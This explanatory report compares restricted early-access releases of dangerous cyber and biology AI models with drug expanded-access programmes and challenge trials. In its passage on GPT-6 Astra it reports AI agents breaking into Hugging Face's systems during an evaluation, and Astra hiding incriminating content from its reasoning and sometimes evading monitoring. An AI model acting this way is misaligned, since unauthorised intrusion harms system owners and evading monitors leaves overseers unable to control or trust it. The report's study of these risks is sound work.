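# Consent-based early access to risky AI models: what drug access programmes and challenge trials can and cannot teach

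## What does it mean to release a risky AI model by consent?

In consent-based early access, a developer gives an AI model it considers too dangerous for general use to a small group of people or organisations who knowingly accept the risks, monitoring and duties that come with it. Everyone else gets the model later, perhaps with stronger safeguards, or never gets it. A prominent example is *Project Glasswing*, run by Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws to organisations whose software many others depend on, including the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

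Medicine has older practices that look similar. Doctors sometimes give patients drugs that no regulator has approved, and researchers sometimes infect volunteers on purpose. Whether these practices can help justify releasing a risky AI model depends on how alike the cases are, especially in who could get hurt.

### Frontier models, dangerous capabilities and bystanders

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The term has no single agreed definition, and *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, a model counts as frontier if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day. Another definition also requires that the model could seriously endanger public safety. A model can meet only one of these conditions. A dangerous model stays dangerous after better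 models overtake it, and a new model can be the most capable without being able to do severe harm. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes a frontier that moves with technical progress and with the tools and permissions people give a model, and it sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power.

Tools and permissions matter because users rarely get a model on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which adds a chat interface, web access and other parts to the model. A developer can therefore release some of these parts and hold back others.

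A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause severe harm if someone misused it or if the model acted wrongly. The example behind Glasswing is finding and exploiting software flaws unaided. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains how a developer can check for such a capability. The developer first chooses a capability threshold, the level at which access to the model would significantly increase somebody's ability to cause severe harm, compared with the tools they already have. It then tests the model on proxy tasks that should track the capability. These may be multiple-choice questions or practical jobs, and in some trials people attempt a difficult task with the model's help. The evidence remains indirect, because nobody can ethically run the full test of whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help.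 A threshold that depends on whether the help is "meaningful" also leaves a lot to judgement.

The simplest argument for release is that the model cannot do the harm, which low scores support. When scores are high, the developer must instead show that its safeguards will hold. Shah and colleagues count vetting users among those safeguards, along with monitoring and training the model to refuse harmful requests. Consent-based early access therefore applies when the developer already has reason to think that the model could do serious damage.

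A participant is a person or organisation that joins an early-access programme or a medical study. A bystander is anyone the study or release may harm who did not agree to take part. Releasing a model that can attack software may put a great many bystanders at risk. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, says the Glasswing model found a flaw, since patched, in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used in billions of devices. The model built an attack that would let a criminal forge certificates and host a fake bank website that looks genuine. The bank's customers have no say in who gets such a model, and few will have heard of wolfSSL.

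### Staging by users, by functions and by time

Early access for a small group is one form of staged release, which means making a model available in steps and adding users, functions or both as evidence comes in. According to *Staged release*, a post on the forum LessWrong, in 2019 the term meant publishing weaker versions of a model before the full one. It later came to cover almost any narrow first release.

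One option is to restrict who uses the model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) describes Google's staged release, which can start with internal testing, move to trusted outside testers and then open to a small share of ordinary users. Google may also add countries and languages one after another, and it tests further before giving under-18s access.

A developer can instead restrict what the model does, giving everyone a weaker version or one without outside tools or fine-tuning (further training on a user's own data). Shah and colleagues describe a more precise method, which checks for permission only when somebody tries to use the dangerous capability. People who have passed a review can continue, and everyone else can still use the rest of the model.

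Time is the remaining variable, and a delay is useful only if somebody acts during it. In the game-theoretic model of *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a defender who gets a new AI model early can start shipping patches while the attacker still works with the previous generation, so the length of this window becomes something to optimise. Developers do not fully control how long the delay lasts, though. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model) later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

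Releases usually mix these methods, but only staging by users depends on anyone's consent, because it needs a monitored group of people who agree to use the model. A developer can switch off fine-tuning or postpone a launch without asking anybody.

How much staging adds is open to dispute. *Staged release* argues that small advances need little smoothing, and that a laboratory that tested its models and blocked misuse well would hardly need stages. Staging matters more where a laboratory does these things badly, or where even a modest advance could make catastrophic misuse possible. Anthropic was in such a position in May 2026, when it wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent the misuse of models as capable as the one in Glasswing.

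### History: from GPT-2 to structured access

The models in this history are obsolete, but developers still use the release methods they tried out on them. In February 2019 the American company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (roughly another word for weights) that could write coherent paragraphs, which was new at the time. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misleading news articles, impersonation and spam among the possible abuses, and OpenAI at first published only a version with 124 million parameters. It then released versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model in November. OpenAI said it staged the release to "give people time to assess the properties of these models".

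OpenAI also shared the larger versions of GPT-2 early with selected partners, who are the closest 2019 equivalent to today's participants. By August, four research organisations were studying the unreleased full model, and OpenAI had drawn up a standard legal agreement for sharing models. The partners' findings informed the final decision. In a Cornell University survey, which OpenAI reported in November, text from the full model received a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public. The small difference made OpenAI more inclined to publish the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse.

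It is hard to say what the delay achieved. Misuse may have been rare because OpenAI waited, or because GPT-2 was too weak to be of much use to criminals. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and by November other developers had released larger ones. OpenAI still kept to its schedule, partly to provide a test case of the whole process. Toby Shevlane, then at Oxford, interviewed 42 members of the AI research community for *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a dissertation that covers this episode. It found that such restrictions are precarious in a scientific field where researchers expect one another to share their software.

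The company changed its method with GPT-3 in June 2020. It kept the weights on its own servers and let approved customers send text to the model and receive text back through an application programming interface (API). OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: selling access would pay for research, the model was too large for most organisations to run, and the company could respond to misuse by ending access, which it could not do with a published model. Before an application went live, OpenAI asked how open-ended it was, who its end users were and how the customer planned to deal with misuse. It cut off access for uses such as harassment and spam.

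This controlled stage ended in November 2021, when OpenAI (2021) removed the waiting list, a step it attributed to progress on safeguards, including a free content filter. Looking back on about two years of use, OpenAI reported that misuse often differed from what it had feared most, and that it would have learned far less from research alone. This is evidence that early use informs later decisions, but it is weaker evidence of how much a company can learn from a small group, because tens of thousands of developers were using the platform when the waiting list ended.

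*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) turned the GPT-3 arrangement into a general theory. It starts from the fact that a trained model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. However much of the information a developer shares, recipients know either too little to use the model at all or enough to use it for anything. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, but users could find substitutes online. Recipients can also pass the information on, and nobody can take it back.

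Structured access avoids this by letting people use the model while withholding the information behind it. It needs two sets of controls. Use controls limit who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or copying the model to get around those limits. GPT-2's release was not structured access by this standard, and Shevlane classes it as selective disclosure.

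Whether a model is hosted or open-weight matters for consent because a developer can hold participants to their terms only if it can see what they do and end their access. It can do neither with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, so it has to trust participants to keep to the terms. Solaiman points out that even with a hosted model, participants can share passwords or screens with outsiders.

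In 2024 the purpose of early access began to shift from studying a model's harms to helping participants who need the model. The partners given early access to GPT-2 in 2019 studied how harmful it was. In a comment to the US government, OpenAI (2024) suggested that operators of critical infrastructure might get early access to powerful models to improve their defences against attacks that use AI. The company compared this with "responsible disclosure", in which security researchers keep a newly found flaw quiet until defenders have had time to fix it.

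### What a participant agrees to

A bank that joins such a programme to search its own software for flaws will probably sign one contract, but that contract can contain three different agreements.

The bank can weigh and accept risks to itself, as it does with other new software. The model might disrupt a system it is examining or overwhelm the security staff with false alarms. It also produces a list of unrepaired weaknesses, which would be useful to a thief.

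The bank may also agree to let the developer monitor its use of the model. The developer, or an automated filter, then examines what the bank types in and what the model returns, including the bank's source code and its unfixed flaws. Monitoring protects other people from misuse by the bank's staff or by an intruder with a stolen password, but it requires the bank to give up some confidentiality.

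The terms of release might also require the bank to report flaws to whoever maintains the software, warn other firms or keep silent. These duties can change while a programme is running, as they reportedly did for JPMorganChase. According to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*, a nondisclosure agreement at first kept the findings of Glasswing's partners inside the programme, but Anthropic dropped that restriction in May 2026 so that the bank could share its findings with regulators and smaller banks. A change like this affects what a participant may or must tell others, but it does not make the model any safer for the bank to use and need not alter what the developer can see.

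A party can make one of these agreements without the others. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) for outside safety researchers allowed the company to review their prompts and the model's answers but did not require them to give any feedback. A bank could reasonably do the opposite, promising to report every flaw but refusing to let outsiders read its code. The bank would also be consenting only for itself, not for its customers or for the smaller banks that run the same software.

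### The argument from medicine

Expanded access, or compassionate use, is the legal use of an unapproved drug to treat a seriously ill patient outside a clinical trial. The patient hopes to benefit and bears the drug's main risks.

In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect consenting volunteers under controlled conditions. The volunteers can usually expect little or no medical benefit, and they accept the risk so that researchers can learn, for instance, whether a vaccine works.

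Taken together, the two practices suggest an argument for giving risky AI models to selected users:

1. Some users have an urgent need for the model, such as defenders who must find flaws in their software before attackers do.
2. These users can understand the risks and consent to them.
3. A small group under monitoring limits the harm that the model can do.
4. The group's experience informs the decision about wider release.
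5. Therefore a developer is justified in giving such a group early access before anyone has shown that the model is safe.

Expanded access mainly supports the claim about urgent need, while challenge trials mainly support the claims about containment and learning. Both rely on consent. Even if all four premises are true, some of the remaining harm may fall on bystanders who were never asked. The conclusion therefore also requires that this harm be small enough to impose on them. The following sections test the premises and this assumption, beginning with what AI companies did in 2026.

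## How have AI companies run restricted releases?

OpenAI and Anthropic began 2026 with different ways of restricting models that are good at attacking software. OpenAI asked security workers to identify themselves and relaxed its safeguards for those who did. Anthropic gave a stronger model to only a few dozen organisations. By October both companies had tiered application systems, in which applicants who passed more checks faced fewer safeguards.

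### Trusted Access for Cyber and Project Glasswing

OpenAI launched its pilot on 5 February, together with GPT-5.3-Codex, its strongest model for cybersecurity at the time. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) in a piece of code may come from its owner or from an attacker, so a safeguard that blocks attackers also blocks owners. OpenAI therefore refused fewer requests from users who verified their identity, while automated monitors kept checking for suspicious activity. Teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join a separate, invitation-only programme.

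Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its model Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. *Claude Project Glasswing* lists twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself. Most of the others are large technology and security companies, such as Apple, Microsoft and CrowdStrike. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised participants usage credits worth as much as $100 million, and said it would donate $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software. It priced the model at $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens.

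On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. An attack on any of these organisations' software could do a lot of damage. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners had to meet security requirements before they got the model, but Anthropic's announcement did not list the requirements.

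A week after the Glasswing launch, OpenAI rejected the idea that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, using identity checks that it hoped to automate. But it first offered its most permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to a smaller group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. This version of GPT-5.4 refused less security work and could analyse compiled software without the source code.

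The two programmes also had members in common. Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks were Glasswing launch partners, and OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists all five as participants. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to American and British government evaluators so they could test its abilities and safeguards.

Trusted Access later became part of Daybreak, OpenAI's wider collection of cyber models, access rules and code-scanning tools. In August OpenAI divided Daybreak access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue relaxes safeguards on general-purpose models for defensive work. Daybreak Red adds models trained specially for cybersecurity, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, introduced at the same time. Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that many defenders had been running into refusals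 from frontier models. Cost was another obstacle, and in September OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services.

### Who gets in now

Security teams can now apply for a Mythos model through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. The programme used to offer one level of access to some of Anthropic's general models, Opus and Sonnet. On 6 October it moved to three tiers and added Mythos.

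The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access allows penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weak points) and writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). Only organisations can apply, and at most 75 people in each can use it. Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfer networks. It is limited to 25 users, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application.

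Individuals must show an identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must give their registration number and describe their security work. Red Team applicants must provide further evidence. An established testing firm can offer an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof must show at least two certified testers, a year of business registration and a sample of its work. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

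Account security matters because a stolen login would give an outsider the same access. Anthropic enforces some of the rules through software. For example, if an organisation exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose the extra access. Other rules depend more on trust. For the two higher tiers, organisations attest that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use.

OpenAI has similar rules for Daybreak. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and they must be adults with a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. The process for companies is longer. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a company fills in a form, an outside firm, Persona, verifies the business, and OpenAI then decides whether the company suits Blue, Red or both. GPT-6 Cyber, a model from November, requires a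 further approval, and by default it accepts requests from software only if they come from internet addresses the company has registered.

### What participants may do with the model

Most of the safeguards at issue are refusals. Either the model declines a request, or a classifier (a separate program that screens requests and answers) blocks it. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows what changes at each level by comparing different versions on the same tasks.

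The first task was to write a working exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites, so that a defender could check a repair. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote the exploit and its documentation. The next task was to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access offered only defensive checks, while GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and successfully tested it on a local test service.

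OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so participants at this stage were getting permission to use abilities that the ordinary model already had. Later models in the series also added ability. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the November model as better at finding and fixing flaws, and as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. That training addresses a different risk, which is that even an honest participant could lose control of a model that attacks the wrong machine.

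Admitted users still face limits. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service until it fails), physical damage and several other activities in all three of its tiers. OpenAI forbids participants from testing systems they neither own nor have explicit permission to examine. Neither company can tell from a request alone whether the user has that permission, because an authorised test and a crime may involve identical commands.

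Both programmes therefore continue to monitor participants after admission. By default, Anthropic's programme requires that people be able to review warnings from its automated systems. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service does not yet support this review, so most customers cannot use the programme there. Both programmes also limit participants' ability to stop the developer from storing their data.

A restricted model can affect many more organisations than those listed as participants, because some participants can use it to serve their own customers. Anthropic lets approved security firms use Claude on behalf of clients if the firm's staff operate the model and review what the client receives. It does not yet approve products in which customers can prompt the model themselves. OpenAI bars ordinary Daybreak members from passing their access on, but lets approved companies in its Daybreak Cyber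 Partner Program build the models into security products and services.

### The "Critical" threshold and GPT-6 Astra

In September OpenAI gave the public a model more dangerous than those it had restricted in spring. The decision rested on its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for measuring dangerous capabilities and choosing safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

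- Without human intervention, it can find zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maintainers) of all severity levels and develop working exploits for them in many hardened, real-world critical systems.
- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets.

"Hardened" means someone has taken special care to protect the system. Both conditions concern what the model can do alone, so a model that only helps an expert work faster would not meet them.

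GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at this level. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because those flaws might have appeared in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer, serious flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws (zero-days). Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. For the browser, it built an attack that could run commands on a computer when the browser opened a prepared file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

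Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated "Critical" can still be released, but it needs stronger safeguards during development and before launch. These must protect against malicious people misusing the model and against the model taking harmful actions that nobody authorised. OpenAI agents had already taken such actions during a cybersecurity evaluation, when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI afterwards paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed parts of its release.

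OpenAI released Astra broadly on 3 September. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used jailbreaks (tricks for getting round safeguards) to seek forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account monitoring back up the model's refusals. A separate system checks Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools, and can stop a task that looks unauthorised.

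This monitoring is less dependable than it would be if Astra's reasoning were easier to read. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told the model to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. Most of the evidence comes from such tests, however, and in OpenAI's other evaluations Astra broke security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

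When OpenAI released Astra broadly, it restricted the model's most advanced cyber functions. It planned to give them first to a small group of testers and then to Daybreak Blue members. In late 2026, Blue members could still use Astra only with the same safeguards as everybody else, while approved Red organisations could use it with fewer refusals. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra followed the same pattern. OpenAI says it is working on extending the version of Astra with fewer refusals to Blue members.

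### GPT-Rosalind and biology

OpenAI applied the same approach to biology with GPT-Rosalind, a model for research in the life sciences and drug discovery. It opened a research preview to eligible institutions on 16 April. The application form, *Request access*, lists legitimate scientific research as one of the conditions for entry. Organisations that do not need the specialised model can use a separate form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, to apply to do biological work on OpenAI's general-purpose models.

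For cybersecurity models, a developer can ask a penetration tester for written permission from the owner of a computer system, but in biology nobody can authorise work on a pathogen on behalf of everyone it might infect. A laboratory can still show that it exists and does real research, so access to biology models depends heavily on the applicant's institution. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes one route for organisations with Enterprise or Business agreements and another for academic laboratories at American universities. Buying a subscription does not give access, and only approved users within an organisation can use the model.

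Through its Rosalind Biodefense programme, OpenAI also pays for trusted developers to use the model to build tools against biological threats.

### How a restricted stage ends

None of these programmes has so far ended with the company releasing the restricted model to everyone in its permissive form. On 2 June, Anthropic still lacked the strong and precise safeguards it wanted before general release. *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All* (Poireault, 2026) reported that about a week later Anthropic introduced Mythos 5, again with restricted access, and Fable 5, a version with safeguards that was available to everyone. Anthropic seems to have solved the problem partly by accepting less precise safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the current Mythos and Fable as the same underlying model, with safeguards on Fable that block or limit its performance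 in risky areas.

A US government order suspended access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, and late that month the Commerce Secretary cleared Mythos 5 for trusted defenders while Fable 5 remained restricted, according to Constantin (2026), in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*. In August, Anthropic widened access again by adding Mythos 5 to Claude Security, its code-scanning product. SecurityWeek reported then that the verification programme would later include Mythos models, and it now does. Mythos 5.2 costs from $8 per million input tokens, about a third of the price in April.

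GPT-Rosalind left its research preview on 11 September. Eligible organisations worldwide could then apply for access, though they still needed approval, and published prices were due to take effect in October, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI is retiring another restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. It will remove the model from its API in February 2027 and has told users to move to newer cyber models.

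| Programme | Who may enter | Main checks | What access adds | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (April) | Organisations behind critical software: about 50 at first, then about 150 more | Choice of partners by Anthropic; security requirements | Mythos models for defensive work | Mythos also available through verification programmes; Fable, with safeguards, for the public |
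| Cyber Verification Program (three tiers since October) | Individuals for the lowest tier; organisations for all tiers | Identity or business verification; account security; proof of testing work for higher tiers | Fewer cyber safeguards on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet | Open to applications |
| Trusted Access for Cyber (February), now Daybreak | Individuals for Blue; organisations for Blue or Red | Identity or business verification; account security; separate approval for Red | Fewer refusals on general models; specialised cyber models for Red | Open to applications; extra approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
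| GPT-Rosalind (April) | Eligible companies, institutions and US university laboratories | Review of the organisation and its research | A specialised model for biology | Out of preview, but still by approval |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | General users; selected organisations for advanced cyber work | Daybreak Red approval for advanced cyber work | Fewer cyber refusals | Standard safeguards for everyone outside Red |

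The restricted stage has thus become a lasting division between users. The public gets a capable model with safeguards, vetted users get more of its functions, and each new model starts with its own rules about what each tier may do. Companies now stage access by function as much as by time, and a participant may be monitored for as long as their work requires the extra functions.

### What participants learn and what they sign

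The companies have published far more about duties and monitoring than about how participants come to accept risks.

One participant posted the approval email that Anthropic sent on 2 September, under the older, single-tier version of its verification programme. In the email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic explained that it had relaxed safeguards only for the uses in the application, would continue monitoring and could narrow or revoke the access. It listed work that it would still block, such as developing ransomware, and warned that it might block some legitimate work by mistake. The email does not warn that the model might damage the participant's own systems or act outside its instructions, though such a warning could appear in other documents. Under the current procedure, applicants accept the terms before they submit the application,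 so a warning in the approval email would come too late to inform that decision.

OpenAI has been more open about what could go wrong with Astra. Besides the weakness in monitoring, it told users that safety checks might slow, pause or stop their work, including tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity. For GPT-5.6-Cyber, it recommended keeping the model away from sensitive working systems, monitoring what it does and defining which targets and actions it may attempt, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*.

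Participants may not understand a risk just because a company has published it. The entry checks that Anthropic and OpenAI describe for their cyber programmes establish who applicants are, what work they do and how they protect their accounts, but not whether they know what the model might do wrong. A large bank's security team probably doesn't need to be tested on this, but an independent researcher who gets Defense Access after two days might.

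The agreements behind Glasswing are secret, though part of their content came out in May, when Anthropic loosened the rules on sharing findings. An Anthropic spokesperson told Techzine that there had never been a specific Glasswing nondisclosure agreement, but that partners had asked for confidentiality and the agreements they signed included it. Outsiders cannot tell whether partners also accepted particular risks in writing, or who would pay if the model caused damage. Glasswing may well be the programme with the best-informed members, given how closely Anthropic worked with them, but the public cannot confirm this.

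Applicants to the Cyber Verification Program accept its terms in an online portal and can download a copy. Firms that want to use Claude for their customers must accept an additional agreement, and a company officer has to sign off. Daybreak members agree to OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy, which prohibits work that is unauthorised or goes beyond the permission they have. OpenAI described no terms for testers when it announced its plan to give them Astra's advanced functions first.

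The person who accepts the terms is often not the person who uses the model. An administrator applies to Anthropic for the whole organisation, and on Team plans, approval automatically relaxes the safeguards for every user. Under Daybreak, by contrast, the relaxed safeguards are off at first. An administrator has to enable them for particular people or projects, and employees who sign in to OpenAI's coding tool Codex through ChatGPT must also turn them on themselves. That step gives those employees a choice, but it is poor evidence of informed consent.

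Applicants to Daybreak do learn about one risk to other people. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that its identity and use checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". A bank that applies after reading this has accepted that another member may abuse the model, but most of the people whom such a member attacks will not have seen the form.

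## How does expanded access to unapproved drugs work?

To get an unapproved drug, an American patient normally needs the agreement of their doctor, the drug's maker, an ethics board (an independent committee that reviews research on people) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator. Accepting the drug's risks is not enough, even though most of them fall on the patient.

### Origins in the AIDS crisis

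Before 1987, some patients received unapproved drugs through informal arrangements, as the FDA (2009) noted when it issued its current rules. In 1987 the agency formally allowed access to unapproved drugs for serious illnesses. According to a later FDA summary, the drug had to be in a controlled trial or have completed its trials, and the company had to be actively seeking approval.

Many people with AIDS were dying before researchers could finish the drug trials, and some could not join a trial because they were too ill or lived too far away. In October 1988 the activist group ACT UP surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland to demand faster access to experimental drugs. The government responded with the "parallel track" policy, adopted in April 1992, which let people with HIV-related disease take a promising drug during its controlled trial if they could not join the trial. Stavudine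 was the first drug made available this way. The trials had to continue because treating patients outside them would not by itself show whether a drug worked.

The FDA's present rules date from 2009 and cover any serious disease.

### One patient, step by step

Suppose a woman has a rare cancer that no approved drug has slowed, and her doctor wants to try an experimental one. The doctor first asks the company that makes it. Companies must publish their policy for handling these requests, but the FDA's current guidance, *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use* (2026), explains that the agency cannot compel them to supply a drug.

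If the company agrees, it usually also lets the FDA consult the data it has already submitted on the drug. The doctor then has to supply little more than the patient's own details, on a form that takes about 45 minutes. The conditions for approval are in the federal regulations, which the government publishes online as eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*:

1. The patient has a serious or immediately life-threatening condition. "Serious" means that it substantially affects her daily life and is usually persistent or recurrent, so she does not have to be dying.
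2. She has no comparable or satisfactory alternative. The doctor must list the treatments that would normally come first, or explain why the experimental drug is preferable. She must also be unable to get the drug in a trial.
3. The potential benefit to her justifies the potential risks, and those risks are not unreasonable given her disease.
4. Supplying the drug will not interfere with the trials needed to approve it.

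The doctor and the FDA assess the risk separately. The doctor, who knows the patient, must conclude that the drug is probably no more dangerous to the patient than the disease. The FDA may know more about the drug, because it sees confidential results from other studies. It can therefore refuse a request that looks reasonable to the doctor, often without being able to explain why.

A single patient can receive a drug before it has completed phase 1, the first stage of testing in people, which typically involves 20 to 80 participants. The FDA requires only enough laboratory and animal evidence to justify testing the drug in one person. In practice, most drugs are much further along. In *Availability of Investigational Medicines* (2018), Puthumana, Miller and colleagues studied 92 approved drugs and found that expanded access began a median of 10 months before approval. The study left out drugs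 that the FDA never approved, some of which patients may have received at an earlier stage.

The patient must also give informed consent. The FDA's model form says that the drug is unapproved, that it may not help or may make her worse, and that it may have unknown side effects. She can stop treatment at any time. The form also says that the FDA may order her doctor to end the treatment because of information that neither she nor the doctor is allowed to see.

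An ethics board must then review the plan. Normally a majority of its members must meet, but for a single patient the chair or another designated member can decide alone. Treatment can start 30 days after the FDA receives the application, or sooner if the agency agrees. In an emergency, the doctor can telephone the FDA and begin treatment as soon as an official authorises it. The doctor must then notify the ethics board within five working days and send the FDA the written application within 15.

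Permission normally covers one course of treatment, after which the doctor or company must send the FDA a summary of the results. The company may not advertise the drug as safe or effective. It needs the FDA's permission to charge for the drug, and for a single patient it can recover only the direct costs of supplying it.

### Programmes for larger groups

When several patients want the same drug, the FDA may ask the company to enrol them in a single intermediate-size programme. Such programmes also suit drugs that nobody is developing, for example because the disease is too rare for a trial. The FDA must see enough safety evidence to justify a trial of about the same size, and at least early signs that the drug might work.

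A treatment protocol allows widespread use, usually late in development. The drug must be in a controlled trial or have completed its trials, and the company must be actively seeking approval. For a serious disease, the evidence normally comes from phase 3 trials, which typically involve several hundred to several thousand people. The FDA can accept less evidence if patients are likely to die within months. No fixed number of patients separates the two types of programme, and the full ethics board must approve the plan in both.

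### The FDA's record

The FDA almost never refuses a request for one patient. Its *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data* show that from fiscal 2019 to 2023 it allowed 17,806 of 17,964 new single-patient applications, or 99%. More than a third of those applications were emergency requests for biological products made in fiscal 2020, the year Covid-19 arrived. Fiscal 2023 was more typical, with 2,288 applications. The agency was somewhat stricter about larger groups, allowing 313 of 350 requests over the five years, or 89%.

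These rates do not show how many patients get the drugs they want, because a request normally reaches the FDA only after the company has agreed to provide the drug. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, told FactCheck.org that companies are far more likely than the agency to refuse (*No Evidence for Trump’s Right to Try Claim*, 2026).

The FDA allows almost all expanded access requests, but it recommends changes to some of them. Jarow, Lemery and Bugin found in *Ten-Year Experience for the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research, Part 2* that the agency turned down 62 of almost 9,000 requests over ten years. Its reasons included unsafe doses, evidence that the drug did not work for the disease, and an adequate alternative being available. The FDA had recommended changes to the dose, the safety monitoring or the consent form in 11% of a random sample of 150 non-emergency requests that it allowed.

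GAO's *Investigational New Drugs* (2017), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, found that companies sometimes hesitate to provide expanded access because they fear that a patient's death will lead the FDA to halt their trials. This has happened very rarely. In an FDA analysis of more than 10,000 requests from 2005 to 2014, adverse events in expanded access led the agency to halt or restrict 2 of 1,033 commercial development programmes (0.2%), according to slides published by the National Academies. By comparison, the FDA put 7.9% of all commercial programmes on hold during the period. ACRP's *FDA Pushes Sponsors to Expand Treatment Access After Successful Trials* (2019) reports that both cases followed the deaths of cancer patients shortly after an infusion, and both holds were later resolved.

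The 0.2% figure should reassure companies more than patients, because it measures how often programmes were interrupted and excludes any injury or death that did not lead to a hold.

### Abigail Alliance and the right to take a risk

The Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs, a group of terminally ill patients and their supporters, sued the FDA to establish a constitutional right to drugs that had passed only limited safety trials. A federal district court rejected the claim in 2004. In 2006 a panel of the appeals court in Washington accepted it, relying partly on the right to refuse life-sustaining treatment, as SCOTUSblog explained. The full appeals court reheard the case and ruled against the patients eight to two in August 2007, according to FDA Law Blog's *D.C. Circuit Court Rules in Abigail Alliance Case* (2007).

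In the majority opinion, Griffith (2007) concluded that such a right was not "deeply rooted in this Nation's history and tradition", the test for fundamental rights that the Constitution does not list. The FDA therefore needed only a rational basis for its policy, and the court found one. The court also rejected an argument based on self-defence. California Healthline's *Court Denies Terminally Ill Patients Access to Experimental Drugs* quotes Griffith's reply that self-defence cannot create a right "to assume any level of risk" regardless of the medical judgement behind clinical testing. He pointed out that a toxic drug can hasten even a dying patient's death.

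Rogers, dissenting in *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach*, accused the majority of misdescribing the right and misunderstanding the stakes. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2008.

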